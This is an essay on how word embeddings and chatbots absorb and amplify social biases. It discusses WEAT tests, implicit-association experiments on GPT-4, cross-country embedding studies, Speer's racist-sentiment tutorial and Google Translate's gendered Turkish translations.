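WEAT can detect associations only among the words researchers choose to test. Caliskan's word lists come from psychologists, who had already found the same associations in people. The lists contain no verbs for commanding or complying, so tests using them could not have found the bot's "instructed" for men and "consented" for women. To check whether that pair is an accident, as it may be, a researcher could choose a set of verbs for commanding and a set for complying before looking at any vectors, and then run a WEAT on them.

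Several researchers have tried to automate the search for bias. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains* also describes a program that sorts the Google News vocabulary into 3,000 groups of related words and lists the most male and most female words in each. One group is about food, which doesn't appear on the psychologists' gender lists. Its male terms include "juicy steaks" and "hearty", and its female terms include "champagne truffles" and "decorate cupcakes". Bolukbasi's analogy program had already paired cupcakes with pizzas, and six of ten raters called that a stereotype.

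The statistics for these groups are weaker evidence than they look, because the program chose the words that leaned furthest towards one gender and the test then measured the same lean. Chaloner and Maldonado report an average effect size of 1.89 for the Google News groups, with p below 0.001 in every case, but almost any group chosen this way would pass. Many of the groups also consist mainly of people's names, which nobody would call a harmful bias. An open search like this can suggest hypotheses, but confirming them requires new words or new data.

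*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) also describes a program that finds associations automatically, starting from lists of names. As an outside check, crowd workers confirmed that most of these associations match human stereotypes. The paper gives caste as an example of a bias that researchers might overlook, because someone in the United States might never think to test whether a model treats some Indian surnames worse than others.

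### Association tests on chatbots

Chatbots are harder to test this way because most companies don't release the vectors inside their models. Companies also train chatbots to avoid openly prejudiced answers, so researchers look for bias indirectly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) groups their methods into word association, text generation and decision-making.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the psychologists' test into a written instruction. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. With wedding words and office words, the score is

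bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about the office) − 1

A score of 1 means a complete match with the stereotype, 0 means no preference and −1 means a complete reversal. In one example, GPT-4 divided fourteen school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven assigned to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

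The researchers used 33,600 prompts to test eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. The biased models included GPT-4, which had done well on standard bias tests. For instance, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 pointed this out 98% of the time. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones. All eight models are now several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current chatbots.

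The instruction also requires the model to choose a name for every word, so a model that has merely learned the stereotype might use it to complete an otherwise arbitrary task. Bai and colleagues therefore tested decisions too. In one test, GPT-4 had to assign a married couple, Julia and Ben, to lead two workshops, one on weddings and the other on management. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced the decision that followed. It was also much less biased when it didn't have to compare people. When asked whether a female student should study science, it said yes 91% of the time.

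Bai and colleagues compared this method with the older one. They had no access to GPT-4's own vectors, so they ran a WEAT on two embedding models from the same company, OpenAI. The results correlated with GPT-4's word choices at only 0.36 for individual prompts, but at 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. GPT-4's word choices also predicted its decisions better than the WEAT results did. Vectors of the kind that Akten's bot searched can therefore roughly predict which stereotypes a chatbot will show, but they predict individual answers poorly.

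Tests based on human stereotypes may miss some biases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new social biases as they try out different options, and no list taken from human psychology would include those.

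## Akten's argument that models mirror society, and the public debate

Akten compared word models to a mirror, because they learn the prejudices of the people who wrote their training text. He also warned that people read their own meanings into whatever a model produces. He lists his August 2016 essay under a title that refers to both ideas and ends with "projecting meaning onto noise, learnt vs human bias". The two ideas are in tension, because a prejudice that seems to come from the model may come from the reader's interpretation.

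### What the mirror claim says

Akten's plainest statement that models mirror society is in his 2018 interview with Artnome. He said the Google News model has learned the prejudices in its news text, which he called "a reflection of society". He thinks of Google's autocomplete in much the same way. He used it to make a poem in 2014, and he calls the search engine "the keeper of our collective consciousness".

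His essay *Machines That Learn, What Can They Learn? What Will They Learn?*, which Digimag (2017) published in its summer issue, starts with Ada Lovelace's 1843 claim that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Akten contrasts this with Alan Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often not know what is going on inside it. He sees this as both the greatest strength and the greatest danger of machine learning. A program that finds patterns nobody specified can help physicists detect a new particle, but it can also pick up prejudice from the records of past decisions about loans, parole and jobs. The essay doesn't mention word embeddings or the bots.

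Akten writes that the data come from "our actions, our historical records", so the algorithms learn society's biases and then reinforce them, which harms people who are already disadvantaged. He thinks it is even worse when people present such systems as neutral or scientific, and when companies keep the code and data secret. The mirror comparison leaves out the way these systems can change the society they learn from. For example, a program that refuses loans affects who appears in next year's records as a successful borrower.

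### What readers add

The @WordOfMath page on memo.tv leaves open whether the bot's results have any real meaning or whether we are "just projecting ourselves back onto them". Akten took up the same question with images in *Learning to See*, a series he began in 2017.

*Learning to See* (Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2020) explains how the software works. For one version, the software reduces thousands of photographs of the sea to grey blurs and trains a neural network to reconstruct a realistic picture from each blur. After 500,000 rounds of training, the software blurs a live camera image in the same way and gives it to the network. In the gallery version, visitors move cloth and cables around on a table and see waves on the screen. Every 30 seconds the software switches to another network, and the same objects appear as clouds, fire, flowers or galaxies.

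This is a better controlled demonstration than either Twitter bot. Only the training photographs change, while the objects and the network's design stay the same, so the photographs must account for the difference. But the effect is extreme by design. Akten and colleagues write that the work "exposes and amplifies" learned bias, and a network trained to produce only seas cannot draw a table. The Google News model, by contrast, learned from text on thousands of subjects. The artwork shows that training data shape the output, but it does not show how strongly a model trained on such varied text distorts anything.

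Akten applies the same idea to people. On the project page on memo.tv, he writes that the picture in our minds is "not a mirror image of the outside world", because expectations and earlier beliefs shape it, and he asks whether two people who read the same article see the same story. Yet he told Artnome that he likes to use neural networks "as a mirror to ourselves". The two views are compatible, because by the second he means that watching a network misread a table may make people wonder what they misread themselves. That is a good reason to make the artwork, but it isn't evidence that a model's contents match society.

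The bias bot's readers were like those two people with one article. Someone who sees "charities" on the woman's side and "team" on the man's recognizes a stereotype, and probably skips over the sedan and the vans. Projection can also hide a bias, because a reader who shares a stereotype may find the answer so natural that they don't notice the bias.

Akten comes close to this second point when he describes an installation by the artist Hayden Anyasi. The installation photographs a visitor's face and generates a matching news story based on a large collection of newspaper articles. An attractive young white woman might get a story about winning a contest, while a young black man is more likely to get one about crime. Some people might think this just reflects reality, Akten says, but "that expectation is exactly the problem". Anyasi gives the example of a young man whose face illustrated a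 report on a series of crimes. He turned out not to have been involved, but his picture later appeared again.

A program trained on those pages would learn which faces editors put next to crime stories, not who commits crimes. Akten's own example therefore suggests a narrower claim than "a reflection of society", namely that the Google News model reflects what news organizations published.

Projection is a serious problem for the bots as evidence because they relied on readers to interpret a few words. It matters much less for tests in which researchers choose the words beforehand and score them with a formula. Caliskan and colleagues, for example, did not have to interpret a list to find the close match they reported between job words and employment figures.

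### Comparing embeddings with gender gaps

A more demanding test is whether embeddings from different places differ in the way the places do. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, a paper they first presented in 2019, trained a separate word2vec model on English-language tweets from each of 99 countries. They did the same for the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. All the tweets were from 2018. For a group of words W, such as terms for government, they calculated

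lean(W) = mean over W of w · (female − male) / ‖female − male‖

Here "female" is the average vector of a list of female words and "male" that of a list of male words. A higher number means that the group leans further towards the female side. They then compared these figures with official statistics. R² is the share of the variation between places that the lean accounts for:

| Word group | Statistic | R² | Where the words lean more female, women are |
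|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Political empowerment, by country | 0.28 | better off |
| Government | Ministerial posts, by country | 0.25 | better off |
| Workplace | Professional and technical jobs, by country | 0.27 | better off |
| Community and welfare | Economic participation, by country | 0.33 | worse off |
| Threat and danger | Pay compared with men, by US state | 0.51 | worse off |

The first three rows fit the claim that models mirror society. Where women hold more political power, people tweet about politics in terms closer to the female words. Four groups of randomly chosen words had an R² of at most 0.09 for every international statistic, so the method itself is unlikely to have produced the pattern. Still, an R² of 0.28 leaves most of the differences between countries unexplained, and no word group tracked the survey measure of equal pay.

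The R² figures may also be somewhat inflated. Before scoring a word group, the program could use a fifth of the countries to identify and drop words that fitted poorly. It then calculated R² on all the countries, including that fifth. Because the data were only in English, the model also learned from a small and unusual part of the population in many countries. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they don't claim that language causes the gaps or the reverse. They suggest that the link between threat words and pay fits a theory that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but other explanations would fit the correlation just as well.

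A correlation also cannot show that a model mirrors society without exaggeration. Suppose that women hold 40%, 50% and 60% of three kinds of job, and a model behaves as if the figures were 20%, 50% and 80%. The correlation is 1, but the model has tripled each figure's distance from 50%. Caliskan's result for job words and the table above are both compatible with this kind of exaggeration.

### When models exaggerate

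Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured such exaggeration in their 2017 paper *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a program to label who was doing what in photographs. Women made up 67% of the cooks in the training pictures, but 84% in the program's labels for new pictures. Image-labelling software has changed completely since then, so these figures don't describe current programs, but the reason for the effect still applies.

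A program rewarded for correct answers does best by exaggerating. If 67% of cooks in a set of unclear pictures are women, and the program can't tell the men from the women, always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 67% of the pictures is right only 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. The more accurate strategy labels every male cook in those pictures a woman. Akten's lists had a milder version of this problem. They showed only four answers in each direction, so a slight lean could put a word in one list and keep it out of the other.

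*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, found that women appeared younger than men across occupations in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and working men. Nine language models had the same association. A model can therefore reflect its data accurately and still misrepresent society. ChatGPT also added to the distortion, making women younger and less experienced when it wrote résumés and rating older men higher when it evaluated them. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened the participants' own age-related gender bias, which is some evidence for the reinforcement Akten described in 2017.

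### Arguments about remedies

In his essay comparing the papers by Bolukbasi's and Caliskan's teams, Schmidt doubted that embeddings could settle much about society. He wrote that an embedding is only a compressed table of which words occur together, and can't prove anything on its own. Caliskan's team had suggested in a draft that researchers should assume, unless they could show another cause, that people absorb prejudiced behaviour with language. Schmidt replied that finding prejudice in language doesn't make language its source. People may write prejudiced sentences because they, or the institutions they live with, were already prejudiced.

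His doubts made him more willing to alter the models. He said the debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues rests on the assumption that anyone who can name a prejudice can remove it with linear algebra. He called the other team's view, that bias and meaning are inseparable, "more tragic". He argued that if word vectors are a fairly arbitrary tool, engineers lose nothing by making them work better. He also mocked computer scientists' appeals to "domain experts", who he said play the role that angels and scripture play in Thomas Aquinas's philosophy.

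Akten's proposals are about who builds and controls the systems. In the Artnome interview he said that algorithms could be "less prejudiced and fairer than humans on average", but only under strict regulation and with open code and data. He would prefer non-profit developers, and teams with people from many disciplines and backgrounds. He called closed, poorly regulated systems built for profit "an absolute recipe for disaster". He wants diverse teams because, as he also argues in the *Digimag* essay, they are more likely to foresee harm to people unlike themselves. That is plausible, though he cites no evidence for it in either place.

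Akten's bots support his case for openness, since both he and the academic researchers relied on word vectors that Google had made public. But free downloads also spread any biases the vectors contain, because programmers tend to use the best-known model without checking it. Openness lets outsiders find a bias, but someone still has to decide to fix it, which was Schmidt's complaint about leaving the matter to ethicists.

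### The slight uptake of the bots

The bots seem to have had little influence on this debate. Akten's code attracted a few programmers, including moonmilk and perevalovds, whose *ofxWord2Vec* offers a faster library "inspired by the great addon" that Akten wrote. Akten brings up the bots himself in the Artnome interview, but only in one sentence. *Memo Akten on Rituals as Algorithms* (Bauman, 2026), a long interview about his career, does not mention them.

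No fairness paper or policy document that relies on the bots has turned up, although a passing reference would be easy to miss. The closest is the footnote by Nissim and colleagues, which is only about the exclusion of query words. The influence of other people's demonstrations from the same period is easier to trace.

### Caliskan's talk and Speer's tutorial

In December 2016, Caliskan presented her team's results at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. Like Akten, she said the models had absorbed their bias from society. She showed that they also pick up facts. For 50 first names that both men and women use to varying degrees, the gender lean of the vectors correlated at 0.84 with the names' gender split in the 1990 US census. She worried about a "snowball" effect, in which people read biased output, write more biased text and so provide worse training data.

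Caliskan had also tested a German model. It associated Turkish people with unpleasant words, but she couldn't find the stereotype about eastern Germans that psychologists test for. She wondered whether that stereotype had become too old to show up in the language. If so, this slightly supports the claim that models mirror society, since the model would have changed along with its society. A listener objected that a statistical average leaves out groups with their own way of speaking, such as the hackers in the room. Caliskan answered that an ethical human should always be involved, whichever group a system serves.

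Rob Speer's 2017 tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, let programmers reproduce the problem. Speer took a popular set of GloVe vectors and a standard list of positive and negative words, and trained a program to tell the two kinds apart. It correctly classified 95% of the words held back for testing. The program scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, but the same sentence with "Mexican" scored 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, while "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

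Nothing in the program mentions race, and an ordinary programmer might take every step in it, which made it harder to dismiss than a list of odd analogies. Some critics still told Speer that nobody serious built software like this. A month later Speer answered them in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, with results from Perspective API, a tool from a Google offshoot that rates how "toxic" a comment is. Perspective API gave "Hello, my name is Emily" a 4% chance of being toxic and "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" a 21% chance.

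Speer had assumed that the tool used word2vec, but added a correction in April 2018 saying that it didn't. The Perspective team blamed the scores for names on how the tool handled words outside its vocabulary, a vocabulary that included all the typical white American names. This defence is weak because it only moves the bias from the vectors to the word list. By then the team had lowered the scores in its online demo without fundamentally changing the model, so Speer's criticism and a similar report in Engadget had at most a cosmetic effect.

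### The Turkish "o"

The best-known demonstration of the period used Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so an English translation has to use one of the three. On 27 November 2017 the writer Alex Shams posted screenshots of Google's translations on Twitter, including "he is a doctor", "she is a nurse", "he is hard working" and "she is lazy". Mashable's *Google Translate might have a gender problem* (2017) reported on the thread.

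The draft that Caliskan's team released in August 2016 already had the example of the Turkish doctor and nurse, and Caliskan showed an audience similar translations that December, eleven months before Shams's thread. Akten, who grew up in Turkey, had no part in the example. Shams was not the only person to spread it in 2017, since Quartz credits a Facebook post for its collection of translations, which it arranged as a poem.

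The poem follows gender stereotypes less consistently than the screenshots do. Of its 38 lines, 27 have "he" and only 7 have "she". The hairdresser, the secretary, the florist and the belly dancer are all "he", against the usual stereotypes. Adding one word to the Turkish sentence changes "she is beautiful" to "he is very beautiful". The program seems to have used "he" by default and "she" where the association was strong, or for no obvious reason. Quoting only the lines about the doctor, the nurse and the lazy woman would make the program look more consistent than it was.

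Quartz wrote that the program was "merely reflecting a bias that already exists", but added that automation can reinforce a bias by making it look mathematically precise. Google Translate could also exaggerate the bias. It gave one answer per query, so, like the program that labelled cooks, it had the best chance of being right if it always chose the more common gender. If 70% of the doctors in its training text are men, the likeliest pronoun is "he", and every reader who asks gets a male doctor.

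Google told Mashable that such biases were "unsolved problems in computer science". A year later it stopped choosing a single gender when translating many Turkish sentences. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced on 6 December that the website would show both a feminine and a masculine translation. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, described the method four days later. One program detected whether a Turkish sentence left gender open, as about 10% of queries did. The translation system then produced a version for each gender, using a marker at the start of the sentence to specify which one. A final check discarded the pair if the two versions differed in anything except gender. The checks were so strict that only about 60% of the eligible sentences got both translations.

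It is unknown whether the Turkish examples led to the change. Neither Google post mentions Shams, Caliskan or the press reports. Inquirer's *Google to curb gender bias in translation* (2018), an agency report, says the change came "amid criticism" of the program's masculine defaults but names no critics. Johnson's *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (2020) connects the change with Google's own AI principles. According to its statement to Mashable, Google had been working on the problem in November 2017, so some change might have come without the thread.
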